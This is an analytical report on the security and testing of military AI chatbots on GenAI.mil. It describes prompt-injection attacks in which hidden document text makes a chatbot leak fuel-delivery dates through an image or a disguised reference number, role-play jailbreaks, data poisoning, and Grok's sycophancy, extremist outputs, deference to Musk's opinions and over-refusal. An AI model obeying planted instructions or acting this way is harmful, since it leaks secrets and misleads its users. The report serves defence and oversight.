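Chatbot companies store conversations so that users can return to them and engineers can investigate faults. In January 2025 researchers at the cloud-security company Wiz found that DeepSeek, the Chinese maker of the R1 model, had left a database open to anyone on the internet.

Researchers at Wiz listed about 30 of DeepSeek's public web addresses, most of which looked harmless. Two also accepted connections to a database that required no password. It held more than a million log entries, including users' conversations in plain text and secret keys for DeepSeek's systems. An intruder could have taken full control of the database and perhaps copied other files from the server. DeepSeek promptly closed public access to the database after Wiz reported the problem.

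At least one later leak was much larger. Chat & Ask AI, an app that connects users to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, exposed some 300 million messages from more than 25 million users. These totals come from an independent researcher who found the data and analysed a sample of a million messages, according to 404 Media's *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users Private Conversations*. The developers had set up their storage so that almost anyone could register as an authorised user. They reportedly fixed the mistake within hours of hearing about it on 20 January 2026, but the messages may have been exposed for a long time before that, according to Hackread's *Firebase Misconfiguration Exposes 300M Messages From Chat & Ask AI Users*.

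Another go-between, 302.ai in Hong Kong, exposed 17.6 million files, including more than 144,000 chat logs and many business documents, according to Cybernews' *This AI aggregator leaked nearly 18 million files*. Cybernews' researchers found the open storage in early August 2026, and the company closed it about a month later, TechRadar's *Security breach at AI aggregator exposes over 18 million files* reports. Nobody knows whether anyone else had copied the files by then.

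The companies that made the models were not at fault in the last two cases. A customer who checks only OpenAI's security, for example, may overlook another company that keeps a full copy of the same conversations. Ask Sage is also a go-between, so the Army depends on Ask Sage's storage being secure, as well as on the model makers' security.

None of these leaks required tricking the chatbot with a prompt. A company can guard against them as it would for any database, by requiring a password, encrypting the contents, keeping the server off the public internet and having outsiders look for mistakes. It can also delete old conversations so that an intruder can't steal them.

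### Why a spy would want the prompts

Stored prompts can be more revealing than the documents they refer to. A stolen fuel schedule shows when deliveries will arrive, but a week of prompts from the same office might show that an officer expects a shortage, is deciding which base to cut off first and doesn't want headquarters to know yet. The files she uploaded and the chatbot's answers may be stored too.

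A chatbot also puts many people's work in one place. Without it, a spy would have to break into hundreds of mailboxes to learn what hundreds of officers are worried about. If GenAI.mil's near-daily users each sent ten prompts a day, they would produce 5 million a day and reach Chat & Ask AI's 300 million messages in two months.

Deleting prompts quickly would make the stored prompts less valuable to a spy, but security staff need some of them. Investigators of the Chinese ship incident, for example, would want to see the analyst's questions and the chatbot's answers. Staff who monitor accounts also need users' earlier requests. A force could keep routine prompts for a few weeks, move those it needs for an investigation to a separate store, and record which administrators read them.

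### Files that staff can open but shouldn't see

An internal chatbot can expose files even if every computer stays secure. The retrieval software checks whether the user has permission to open a document before adding it to the context window, but not whether the user needs it. In large organisations, many people have permission to open files that have nothing to do with their work, often because someone shared a folder with everybody to save time.

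Microsoft calls oversharing, where files are open to more people than should see them, the biggest data-security risk in adopting its 365 Copilot. Microsoft's *Assess and Remediate Data Oversharing for Copilot Readiness* explains that Copilot doesn't give users any new access but makes their existing access "far more visible and efficient". Its example is a site with sensitive personnel documents that the whole company can open. Nobody notices while people have to browse to the site themselves, but someone who asks Copilot about salaries may get an answer drawn from those documents.

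The Air Force has already had the first part of this problem. In the second half of 2025, it told staff that faulty permissions on SharePoint, Microsoft's system for storing and sharing files, had exposed personal and health data. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Investigating Privacy Compromise on SharePoint Sites* reports that the service had more than 6,000 SharePoint sites and libraries in 2022. Gregory Touhill, a retired Air Force general who now directs a cybersecurity centre at Carnegie Mellon University, told the magazine that many data owners don't properly document who has access to what.

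That incident did not involve a chatbot, and there is no public case of a military chatbot revealing such files. But Microsoft's *RM494508* (2025), a product roadmap entry, lists a version of Copilot for the Defense Department that draws its answers from users' work content. A clerk using that tool could come across badly protected health records without looking for them.

The most thorough remedy is to correct the permissions, although Microsoft warns that this may inconvenience people who rely on the extra access. In *Episode 1*, a guide for Microsoft's customers, Stout (2025) also recommends deleting or restricting sites that nobody uses. Administrators can hide sensitive sites from Copilot while they do this work.

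They can also attach a confidentiality label to a document and block Copilot from using anything with that label. Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) demonstrates the rule with an email about an invented "Project Bunny". Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference to the project but couldn't disclose what the email contained. That reply still confirmed that the email existed.

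That rule failed in early 2026. Customers noticed on 21 January that Copilot was using labelled emails from their Sent Items and Drafts folders. Microsoft blamed a "code issue" and was distributing a fix by 10 February. The damage was probably limited, because people can already read their own sent mail and drafts. But a user could have copied Copilot's summary of a confidential email into a new, unlabelled message.

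Chatbots from companies other than Microsoft may not apply its data-loss rules at all. In May 2026 Microsoft tested several AI tools on files in SharePoint and found that some ignored the rules. Tools that copy SharePoint's permissions at intervals can also rely on outdated ones. If a chatbot copies the permissions at 8 a.m. and an administrator removes a contractor's access at 9 a.m., the contractor can keep asking about the files until the chatbot copies the permissions again. Microsoft had an interest in the results because it was judging its competitors, but a customer could easily repeat the test.

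Audit logs record who opened which file, which helps investigators find out later what someone has seen. A flaw in Copilot, revealed in August 2025, had let users, including potential insiders, access sensitive files without leaving a record. Microsoft fixed the flaw but didn't tell customers that their logs might be incomplete, according to the OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* (2025), an AI-generated summary.

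### Harmless records that add up to a secret

A chatbot can also combine records to reveal a secret that none of them contains. Garrett Lee, a sales executive at the technology company Broadcom, gave MeriTalk a hypothetical example in which a chatbot can search records on maintenance, supplies, equipment and deployments. A user asks which units are likely to have readiness problems in the next 60 days, and the chatbot works out the answer from those records.

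Some invented numbers show how little this takes:

- A maintenance record lists 14 of a battalion's 40 trucks as waiting for new gearboxes.
- A supply record shows that the gearboxes will arrive in 75 days.
- A deployment schedule shows that the battalion leaves in 45 days and needs 32 trucks.

Suppose one record shows which of a battalion's trucks work and when the others will be repaired, a second gives the date it leaves, and a third says it needs 32 trucks. Together, they show that the battalion will leave with 26 working trucks, six fewer than it needs. A mechanic could see the first record every day without learning anything useful to an enemy. A staff officer with all three could work out the shortage by hand, but a chatbot can do it for every battalion in the army in response to one question. A spy would then need only one account with access to all the records.

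Labels don't prevent this because people label each document separately, and the danger comes from combining them. Suppose all three records are labelled controlled unclassified information (CUI). The software checks each label, finds that the user may read CUI and releases all three. The chatbot's answer is new text, so nobody has labelled it. The software could give it the strictest label of its sources, but that would still be CUI, even if a list of unready battalions should be secret. A scanner that looks for sensitive words wouldn't help either, because it would find only trucks, gearboxes and dates.

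US classification rules have long recognised the problem. They allow officials to classify a collection of unclassified facts if together they reveal something that none of them reveals alone. But an official has to notice the combination first. With n sets of records, the number of possible combinations of two or more is

2ⁿ − n − 1

Four sets give 11 combinations, which a security officer could review in an afternoon. Twenty sets give 1,048,555.

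A force can limit which records a chatbot may combine. If each battalion's staff can search only their own battalion's records, someone who steals an account sees only that battalion's shortages. A separate program could also check answers for sensitive subjects, such as unit readiness, and hold them for review. Both measures hinder legitimate work, because a brigade's planners need to know which battalions are short of trucks. The planners could get the full list on a classified network, where it would be better protected.

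Lee's company sells security software, and he didn't cite a real leak. But his example requires only arithmetic and records that a logistics office would want its chatbot to search anyway.

### What separate hosting and a ban on training prevent

Separate hosting is most useful against open databases. If a military chatbot's stored prompts are on servers that the public internet can't reach, strangers can't find them the way Wiz's researchers found DeepSeek's. Separate hosting also keeps shared conversations out of Google's search results. But it doesn't correct bad permissions. The Air Force found that the wrong people could open SharePoint files that were already in a restricted environment.

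A company that promises not to train on customers' data can keep that promise and still store their prompts for years. The promise keeps the text out of the model's weights, but it wouldn't have protected the conversations in DeepSeek's database or the Grok conversations on Google, because those were stored copies.

Microsoft promises Copilot's customers that it won't train its underlying models on their data and that Copilot will follow their existing permissions. The second promise protects sensitive information only if those permissions are set correctly. If a folder of medical records is open to a whole command, Copilot can show those records to anyone in that command.

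Separate hosting also doesn't help when someone enters information the platform isn't approved to hold, such as an officer typing a secret paragraph into GenAI.mil. The public can't see the paragraph, but administrators may have to remove it from the conversation, the stored prompts and any backups. Touhill warned in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Brings ChatGPT into Its Official AI Tool Set* that "once it's in, it's part of the system".

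The same is true of personal data, which staff may not enter into GenAI.mil. Data-loss prevention software could catch some of it by checking prompts. Microsoft's *RM561892* (2026) describes a check that stops Copilot from answering prompts that contain sensitive data, but the Defense Department version was still in development in May 2026.

### Does an approved chatbot reduce leaks?

Staff who have no approved chatbot may use a public one without permission. When the Space Force paused its use of chatbots in 2023, Nicolas Chaillan argued that a ban on government equipment would push people towards personal devices and accounts, where their employer can't see what they enter. The pause affected his company, Ask Sage, so he had a commercial interest. But his argument is plausible, because the Samsung employee who wanted meeting minutes would probably have used a company chatbot if there had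 been one.

Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that NIPRGPT, the Air Force's approved chatbot, gained 80,000 users in its first three months and had 700,000 by the time it closed in December 2025. That conflicts with Pentagon official James Mazol's estimate that only about 80,000 staff used generative AI before GenAI.mil. If the magazine is right, many of GenAI.mil's first million users may have come from another approved tool rather than from public chatbots.

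The number of people who use an approved chatbot doesn't show how many leaks it prevents. Suppose 20 of an office's 100 staff use a public chatbot for work. The military introduces its own, and 60 of the 100 start to use it. The military would report 60 users whether 15 of the original 20 gave up the public chatbot or only 5 did, but the number of people who might leak data through it would fall by three quarters in the first case and by a quarter in the second.

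A more useful comparison would be how much text staff sent to public chatbots before and after GenAI.mil opened. The department could measure this on its own computers, but not on people's phones at home, which were Chaillan's concern.

Approved chatbots also create risks. One may be able to search thousands of documents, so a breach could expose far more than a user who pastes a single document into public ChatGPT. It also stores prompts that spies would like to have. In April 2025 the Army blocked the Air Force's chatbot, NIPRGPT, from its networks, citing cybersecurity and data concerns.

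An approved chatbot is still probably better than a ban alone, because it removes the main reason for using a public one. It will work best if the force also blocks public chatbots on its computers and corrects file permissions before it connects the new chatbot to the files.

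## Do public failures carry over to the military version?

Flaws in a model's weights carry over when the model is moved to a military network, but flaws in the public website usually don't. Grok is the hardest of the three GenAI.mil chatbots to judge because it has had the most public scandals and federal reviewers have published little of what they found.

Grok's critics argue that a product with such a record will fail in government too. An essay in Notice & Comment, the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog, concludes that the government must suspend Grok until it finishes a full safety review. In February 2026 more than 30 organisations asked the White House to bar Grok from federal agencies, according to Public Citizen's *Federal Officials Are Right to Warn About Grok Safety*.

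The Defense Department presents the military version as a different product in a protected environment. At the August launch, it called Grok for Government "engineered for secure, consistent enterprise use". *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports similar assurances that OpenAI's military product will keep data within its own environment and not use it for training. These assurances address concerns about leaks well, but they have no bearing on whether the chatbot's answers are accurate. SecureWorld (2026) asks whether military versions really differ or "simply inherit the same underlying model risks behind a government login page".

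### Where a failure starts

A failure can start in the model's weights, the system prompt, the attached tools, the users or the hosting, which here includes storage, file permissions and any separate filter programs. A military version probably keeps most or all of the weights. It gets new hosting, and often a different system prompt and set of tools. Its users are different people, but they make many of the same mistakes.

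Asking what an engineer would have to change to stop a failure helps identify its origin. DeepSeek's exposed database needed a password, and more training would not have helped. A model that invents references needs better training or a source to check.

| Failure | Main origin | Does it survive the move? |
|---|---|---|
| Obeying instructions hidden in documents | Weights, with retrieval as the way in | Yes, wherever outside text enters |
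| Sending stolen data to an attacker | Tools and hosting | Less often, because fewer routes lead out |
| Answering disguised harmful requests | Weights and separate filters | Partly: refusal training moves, but filters may change |
| Refusing lawful military requests | Weights and separate filters | Partly, for the same reason |
| Hallucination and sycophancy | Weights | Yes |
| Extremist output after a prompt change | System prompt and weights | The old prompt stays behind; the model's reaction to a bad prompt does not |
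| Repeating falsehoods found online | Search tool and weights | Yes, if search is on |
| Sexualised images of real people | Image tool, filters and users | Only if the military version can make images |
| Private conversations in search engines | Hosting | No, though colleagues may still see too much |
| Conversations in an open database | Hosting | Unlikely on properly isolated servers |
| Staff finding files they don't need | Hosting (file permissions) | Yes, if the permissions are wrong |
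| Staff entering forbidden data | Users | Yes, but the data goes to an approved platform |

The conclusions about model weights assume that AI suppliers have not retrained their models for military users. The suppliers have not disclosed whether they did. Many failures also require two things to go wrong at once. For example, a PDF from an outside supplier can cause harm this way only if it contains a malicious instruction and the model follows it.

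### Two bad prompts in 2025

In May 2025 Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa, a debunked claim, in unrelated conversations. According to IT-Online, xAI found that on 14 May someone had changed the system prompt for Grok on X without authorisation to make it give a specific response on a political topic. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) notes that the company had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February.

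xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It also promised constant monitoring and new controls on who could edit the prompts. But it did not disclose who had made the change or exactly how, according to *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*. Grok gave users its own version of the instruction, which is weak evidence, because a chatbot can hallucinate about its system prompt as easily as about anything else.

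If xAI's account is right, this failure started in the system prompt, and there is no reason that text would have been carried over to GenAI.mil with Grok. The same kind of failure could still happen there, because one careless or malicious edit to a military chatbot's system prompt could reach all its users. The department has not said publicly who can make such edits or who checks them.

Grok also questioned the Holocaust death toll that month. The Decoder reported that xAI had not clarified whether the 14 May change was responsible. If it wasn't, the cause may have been in the model's weights or in something Grok found online.

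In a worse episode in July, Grok posted antisemitic remarks on X and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that some replies contained Nazi references that no user had asked for. xAI traced the problem to a software update on the night of 7 July that reactivated old instructions. It blamed these instructions, not the underlying model, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*.

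Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content* lists some of the instructions. They told Grok that it was not afraid to offend politically correct people and should reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering. xAI said these instructions led Grok to ignore its core values to be engaging. The company deleted the old code, rebuilt the system and published a new prompt.

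xAI's explanation is probably true but incomplete. None of the quoted instructions mentions Hitler or Jews. They made offensive answers more probable, but the weights determined how far Grok went. Musk himself said at the time that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", which sounds at least partly like a result of training. Someone could check by giving the same instructions and the same posts to several companies' models. If they all produced Nazi slogans, the instructions would be enough to explain the episode. If only Grok did, its weights would be the bigger problem, and those may be on GenAI.mil now.

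Outsiders can read and object to the prompts that xAI publishes, but they can't confirm that xAI's servers use exactly that text. The published prompt for X also doesn't reveal the one used on GenAI.mil.

### A search tool and an image tool

Grok 4, released the same month, had two faults that started with web search. According to xAI's explanation, quoted in Willison (2025), Grok had no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the internet and picked up a viral meme about "MechaHitler". When users asked what it thought about a topic, it sometimes searched for the opinions of xAI or Musk and matched its answer to them.

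The search tool returned the bad material in both cases, but the model selected what to search for and which results to rely on. xAI's fix was to "tweak" the system prompt, so using the same weights in another product doesn't carry over the fix. If engineers write a new prompt for Grok for Government and leave out those lines, the old behaviour could return.

Musk's opinions could matter in military purchasing. The department recommends Grok for Government to acquisition staff for market research, and Musk's SpaceX sells rocket launches to the Pentagon. If an official asks Grok to compare launch companies and the model still tends to look for Musk's views, it could favour SpaceX even without an attacker. There is no public evidence that the military version does this. The department could test it by swapping the companies' names in otherwise identical descriptions and checking whether Grok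 recommends the same name each time.

In January 2026 Grok's image generator caused a different scandal when users had it make sexualised pictures of real women and of children, which then spread on X. According to BGR's *The Pentagon Is Integrating Elon Musk's Grok AI Days After Huge Controversy*, the tool included a "spicy mode" for explicit content. Researchers estimated that Grok had produced more than three million sexual images, over 23,000 of them of children. Governments from California to Indonesia responded with criticism, investigations or bans. Musk announced that only paying customers would be able to use the image tools, which would reduce the number of such images but would not stop paying customers from making them.

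This failure needed an image generator, weak filters and users who wanted such pictures. The department's launch announcement for Grok for Government lists reasoning modes, workspaces and projects, but no image generator. If the product doesn't have one, this failure can't happen there. The scandal is better evidence about xAI's judgement, since the company chose to release the tool to the public with those filters. A military customer depends on the same judgement for things it can't inspect, such as how xAI trained the model.

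### What federal reviewers found

The first known federal review was a classified study of several language models by the National Security Agency (NSA) in November 2024. *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot* (The Wall Street Journal, 2026) cites people who said the study found security concerns with Grok that it did not find with others, including Claude. The finding deterred some parts of the Pentagon from using Grok. Nobody has said publicly what the concerns were, so outsiders cannot tell whether they came from the weights or from xAI's servers, which the military version would replace. The study also predates Grok 4 by more than half a year.

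The Journal's sources said the Pentagon's AI office declined to use Grok under President Biden because of weak guardrails, the difficulty of tracing the model's training data, and too little red teaming by xAI. All three concern how xAI built the product, so changing where it is hosted would not remove them.

The General Services Administration (GSA) buys goods and services for federal agencies. In 2025 its AI safety team tested Grok 3 and Grok 4 for bias, tried to reproduce the July failures and looked for their cause. Officials then decided that agencies could use Grok 4 within the team's guidelines, according to FedScoop's *xAI strikes GSA deal for Grok after weeks of speculation*. The official who described the tests did not say whether the team had reproduced the extremist answers.

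A later GSA report was much more negative, concluding that Grok-4 was not safe or well aligned enough for general use across the government, according to The News International's *Elon Musk's Grok faces scrutiny from federal agencies amid Pentagon-Anthropic standoff*. The report also described the model as sycophantic and easy to corrupt with biased data. According to The Insider's Russian-language summary of the Journal's reporting, GSA head Ed Forst warned the White House around the new year. White House chief of staff Susie Wiles contacted an xAI executive, who said the company was working on the problems, and she accepted this. GSA's own staff lost access to Grok for several months.

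GSA's two results may be compatible. The Journal quotes the report's finding of "a broader tendency toward unsafe compliance in unguarded configurations". "Unguarded" presumably means without protective instructions or filters. A model could fail such a test and still be acceptable for limited work with strong safeguards, which may be what the earlier guidelines required. GSA has not published the report, so outsiders can't check this reading.

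That phrase is the best public evidence that some of Grok's problems come from its weights, because testers who remove the prompt and the filters are mostly testing the model itself. The department has not named the version used in Grok for Government. If it has the same weights, its safety depends heavily on whatever safeguards the department and xAI have added. If it has newer weights, the finding may be out of date.

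The warning about biased data could mean two things. The Journal describes "data poisoning" as bad data that corrupts the data sets underneath the chatbot. If someone poisoned the training data, the effect is in the weights and would carry over to a military version that uses them. If the testers meant that Grok relies too readily on bad documents in its context window, a curated document collection would help.

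Grok refused 45% of the veterans' questions in the EdgeRunner study, so it doesn't simply agree to everything. The Journal reports that officials also found it good at imitating an adversary, which is useful in war games. The same readiness to play a hostile role could make it easier to jailbreak with a role-play request. GAO's investigators used role-play, among other methods, to get attack plans from Grok and three other chatbots.

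FedScoop reports that GSA approves models in "families", which only makes sense if tests of one version are informative about similar versions. If the government relies on one version's good results when approving another, it should also take bad results into account, at least until it has tested the new version.

### Warren's letter and the August launch

Senator Warren, a Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, wrote to Secretary Hegseth on 15 March 2026 about reports that the Pentagon would allow Grok on classified systems (Warren, 2026). She asked him to respond to ten questions and requests by 30 March. She asked what would prevent Grok from leaking secrets or being compromised by data poisoning, whether the department had made xAI address the NSA's and GSA's concerns, and whether the department had formally tested Grok.

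Her examples vary in how much they prove about a military version. The Grok conversations that turned up on Google came from a share button on a public website, and the images needed a tool that the military may not have. Her stronger examples are Grok's past advice on murders and terrorist attacks and the tests that found it unusually open to bad data, because both problems may come from the model's weights.

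No reply to that letter has become public. In July Warren (2026) complained to Hegseth of a "continued refusal to provide Congress or the public with answers", referring to a different letter, from 23 March, about contract terms. She also asked what tests the department uses to compare the accuracy of different companies' models for a given job.

Pentagon officials had raised similar concerns. Matthew Johnson, the department's chief of responsible AI, stepped down in February, partly because he thought safety had become an afterthought, people familiar with the matter told the Journal. His team had sent memos about Grok's safety problems up the chain of command. A Pentagon spokesman responded that the department was excited to work with xAI and looked forward to having Grok on GenAI.mil "in the very near future".

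Hegseth wanted Grok on the Pentagon's networks by the end of January, but it reached GenAI.mil only on 31 August. The department may have used those seven months to fix the problems, or only to set up hosting. Its launch announcement mentions the IL5 approval but no test of the model's behavior. eWeek's *Pentagon Adds ChatGPT Mil and Grok to Its Secure AI Platform* notes that this approval covers the environment and the information in it, not a model's accuracy.

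### What a closed network changes

A closed network makes data theft harder. If the network had no route to the attacker's server, the logistics officer's chatbot would still follow the hidden paragraph's instructions and collect the fuel dates, but the image meant to send them to the attacker would not load.

GenAI.mil is not closed in this sense. Its Gemini product draws on Google Search results, as the CDAO announced, so it uses text that strangers wrote. Grok may bring in more outside text. When the department announced its agreement with xAI in December 2025, it promised users "real-time global insights from the X platform", according to Stocktwits' *Pentagon Taps Elon Musk’s xAI To Power Military AI Platform*. The August announcement doesn't mention X. If the feature exists, anyone with an X account may be able to put text into a military chatbot's context window by posting. Grok imitated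 posts on X in July 2025.

Classified networks have no such connection, but staff still copy in the news reports, suppliers' manuals and captured files that analysts need. Scanners at the boundary look mainly for malicious programs. A paragraph in white type is ordinary text, so they are unlikely to stop it.

A person can also send out stolen data without knowing it. Suppose the officer asks the chatbot to draft a reply to the subcontractor. Following the instructions in the hidden paragraph, the chatbot adds a "reference number" made from the dates of the fuel deliveries. She reads a polite letter with an odd number at the top and sends it. On a classified network, someone would normally review a document before moving it to a less secure network, but the reviewer might not recognise the number as delivery dates either.

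A misleading summary can do harm without any data leaving the network, so a closed network doesn't prevent it. The report about the Chinese ship's cargo is an example. The error apparently needed no attacker, and the system had access to secret intelligence, so a protected network did not prevent it.

An invented example shows how this limits the benefit. Suppose 100 hidden instructions succeed, of which 60 try to steal data and 40 try to mislead the reader. If the closed network stops nine out of ten thefts, 6 still succeed, along with all 40 deceptions, so harmful attacks fall from 100 to 46. An attacker who knows about the network will try fewer thefts and more deceptions, so the real benefit would be smaller.

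Shared features could spread an attack inside the network. Grok for Government offers reusable "playbooks" meant to store an organisation's knowledge. If a user builds a playbook from a document with hidden instructions, those instructions might reach everyone who uses that playbook. Greshake and colleagues showed in 2023 that an instruction saved in a chatbot's notes could take effect again in a later session. It is not publicly known whether Grok's playbooks have this weakness.

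A closed network also makes repairs slower. Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers, and its customers didn't have to do anything. A supplier can't do that on a network it can't reach, so military staff have to test and install the new version themselves, and watch for attacks without the supplier's help. Independent researchers, who found most of the public flaws, can't examine the military version, though a hostile intelligence service can still practise attacks on the public one.

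### Tests that would settle the question

The easiest useful evidence to provide would be a statement of which weights each military product uses. A supplier could compare cryptographic hashes (short codes calculated from files) of the public and military weights. If the codes match, the files are almost certainly identical, and the department could announce the match without revealing anything about the model. Public tests of the weights would then apply directly to the military version.

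If the weights differ, testers could run the same questions and attacks on both versions. They would need a lot of attempts. Suppose the public version fails 2% of the time and the military one 1%. In 100 attempts on each, testers should expect two failures and one, a difference that could easily be luck. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of attempts on each version is roughly

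n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates. For 2% and 1%, that is about 2,300 attempts on each.

Testers could also change one part at a time, running the military model with its filters off, then with only its system prompt removed, then with search disabled. If Grok for Government behaved well only with its filters on, commanders would know that loosening them for a bomb-disposal unit might bring back the behaviour that GSA described. Finally, testers could plant harmless hidden instructions in documents on the real network and count separately how often data leaks and how often a summary misleads its reader.

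Neither the department nor its suppliers have published a comparison of the public and military versions. GAO and EdgeRunner AI both tested public versions. In March 2026 GSA announced that it would work with the National Institute of Standards and Technology to test models in real federal workflows, which could produce some of the missing evidence. The department could do most of the comparison sooner because it already has both versions.

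## How are military chatbots tested and approved, and what do the checks miss?

Before staff can use a chatbot on GenAI.mil, assessors examine the computers it runs on, and their checks should catch many of the leaks that have affected public products. The checks reveal little about whether the chatbot's answers are true or whether a hidden instruction can change them. The department's principles include testing how a model behaves, but they are guidance, and in February 2026 the office that promotes them had filled only three of its ten posts.

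### What IL5 approval covers

A chatbot gets Impact Level 5 (IL5) approval in much the same way as a payroll system does. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs the department's networks, sets the security requirements for cloud services. Most of these requirements come from the National Institute of Standards and Technology's general catalogue of controls. An assessor checks the supplier's service against the requirements, and DISA grants a provisional authorisation. The military organisation that wants the service then decides whether to accept the remaining risk.

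Suppose the logistics officer asks a chatbot how much fuel a convoy needs. The assessor would have checked that her question is encrypted in transit and in storage, that only authorised people can log in, and that the supplier's other customers can't reach the data. He would also have checked which of the supplier's employees can work on the servers and whether their actions are logged. A database without a password, like DeepSeek's, should fail these checks. But the service would still pass if the chatbot told the officer to send 4,000 litres to a convoy that needs 40,000, because none of the checks involves reading an answer.

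IlSoftware.it's *OpenAI lancia ChatGPT Mil, la "versione militare" di ChatGPT* explains that IL5's requirements concern infrastructure, access, data protection and security controls, so it isn't a fault in IL5 that it doesn't check whether a chatbot's answers are true. The department also approves email servers without checking whether the emails are true, but a chatbot, unlike an email server, writes the text it delivers.

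The tests by DISA and the National Security Agency (NSA) may go further. The public account of them comes from one unnamed former defence official, cited second-hand in Military Times' *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform* (2026), who described them as security testing. That could mean scanning the software for known flaws, or include planting hidden instructions in documents. Outsiders can't tell what a model would have to do to fail.

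ChatGPT Mil went through "months of security testing", according to Defense One. In June OpenAI still expected to launch it in "early July" (Konkel and Kelley, 2026, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says*), but it arrived on 31 August. The testers may have found something that OpenAI had to fix, but slow paperwork would explain the delay equally well.

### Who has to test the answers?

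The department's Directive 3000.09 requires realistic testing and a review by senior officials before most autonomous weapons enter service. A chatbot that drafts travel orders is not a weapon, so the directive doesn't apply to it.

For AI in general, the department relies on six "Responsible AI" tenets from a deputy secretary's May 2021 memo. They encourage officials to verify that a system works and to monitor it once it is in use. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, Alissa Czyz of the Government Accountability Office told NPR that the tenets are "not a department instruction", although the department has signalled that staff should follow them. A manager who skips the tests therefore doesn't break a formal instruction.

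The Pentagon also has an independent office for operational testing, but it concentrates on major weapons and other large programmes. Secretary Pete Hegseth cut its staff by about half in May 2025. Google, OpenAI and xAI test their own models before release, but the military versions may differ.

Another 2026 GAO study, which examined 13 AI purchases at four agencies, found that the department's policy doesn't require officials to collect lessons from such purchases, including lessons about testing. So one command could discover that a product invents references, and another could buy the same product a month later without hearing about it.

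### The military medicine pilot

The department has run at least one large test of chatbot behaviour. In January 2025 its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) announced the results of a red-teaming pilot, in which people deliberately tried to provoke faults. The non-profit Humane Intelligence ran the exercise. More than 200 clinicians and health analysts from the Defense Health Agency, the military's medical university and the armed services tested three popular language models for two possible uses, summarising clinical notes and giving medical advice. They reported more than 800 findings of potential vulnerabilities and biases.

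That is about four findings per person, but calculating a failure rate requires knowing how many prompts each person sent. The 800 findings would mean a failure rate of 20% if each participant sent 20 prompts, but 2% if each sent 200. Several people may also have reported the same fault, and the findings were described as "potential", so it is unclear how many would have harmed a patient.

The choice of testers was the pilot's main strength. A security researcher would recognise a jailbreak but might miss a painkiller dose twice as high as it should be, which a combat medic would probably notice. The CDAO planned to turn the findings into sets of test questions for judging future products, which would let a few staff repeat much of the work of 200 people on every new model.

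The pilot took place about a year before GenAI.mil opened, so it tested older models and none of the platform's products. Matthew Johnson, who led the pilot, was the responsible AI chief who stepped down in February 2026.

### What GAO found in October 2026

A GAO study published on 14 October 2026 provides more recent evidence about the people who are supposed to organise such tests. It covers how the department carries out its Responsible AI principles for military AI in general, including software that recognises targets, so it isn't an assessment of GenAI.mil.

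A 2023 memo authorised ten posts in the CDAO's Responsible AI Division, including one for an AI ethicist, and three were filled as of February 2026. The department's 2022 plan for putting the tenets into practice lists 64 lines of effort, of which 29 were incomplete as of April 2026, Military Times reports. The plan leaves most of the work to the armed services and agencies, so the three staff don't have to test every product themselves, but those organisations rely on the division for guidance and expertise.

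They are also supposed to help one another through a Responsible AI Working Council, which did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. CDAO officials blamed other priorities, including work on guidance for generative AI. Officials from four components, the department's term for its services and agencies, said they ran into problems during the gap that the council could have helped with. Air Force officials, for example, had trouble getting examples of good practice from others while setting up their own oversight, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). The council has resumed meeting but still has no charter that sets its duties or how often it must meet.

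GAO also surveyed ten components about one AI project each. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) gives the main answers:

- Six respondents said their offices had identified risks in using the system in operations, and four said they had not.
- Four said that none of the project's requirements matched the Responsible AI tenets.
- Seven said someone would continuously monitor the system's output after deployment, and three didn't know.

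The answers about monitoring are the most relevant to chatbots, because a model can pass every test before launch and still fail on a document that no tester thought of, but they are limited evidence. Ten projects are under 3% of the 378 that the department had counted by February 2026, and officials thought the true total was probably higher. GAO warned against generalising from the survey. Some projects were at an early stage, so their managers may not have planned the monitoring yet. The survey ran from June to August 2025, several months before GenAI.mil opened.

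Bot Mutiny reports one written response that bears directly on commercial chatbots, in which the Air Force complained that suppliers' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics. A tester who can't see how a supplier trained a model has to find its faults by trying prompts, and may not learn what an update has changed. The Marine Corps reported that the department's Responsible AI tools weren't available on classified systems, where a wrong answer could do the most harm.

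GAO recommended that the CDAO give the council a charter and address the staff shortage. The department agreed to both by email. A GAO representative told NPR on 22 October that the department had not yet made either change, but only eight days had passed. CDAO officials also told GAO they were unlikely to fill the vacancies while the office was being restructured, which is a better reason for doubt than the delay.

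That restructuring began in August 2025, when the CDAO moved under the undersecretary for research and engineering. Andrew Mapes, a senior CDAO official, says in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that the move has let the office work much faster. He and GAO could both be right, since an office can deliver chatbots faster while having too few people to check them.

GAO also wants Congress to consider ordering the department to carry out older recommendations, including one to identify its AI workforce. The department had planned to label the relevant jobs by September 2026, but GAO had received no further information as of September 2025.

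### The January 2026 strategy and its case for speed

In his January 2026 AI strategy, Hegseth treats slowness as the greater danger. The strategy calls for an "AI-first" force on a wartime footing and directs the CDAO to get suppliers' latest models to the department within 30 days of public release. It lists testing and accreditation among possible obstacles to rapid fielding, and creates a board that can waive requirements not set by law.

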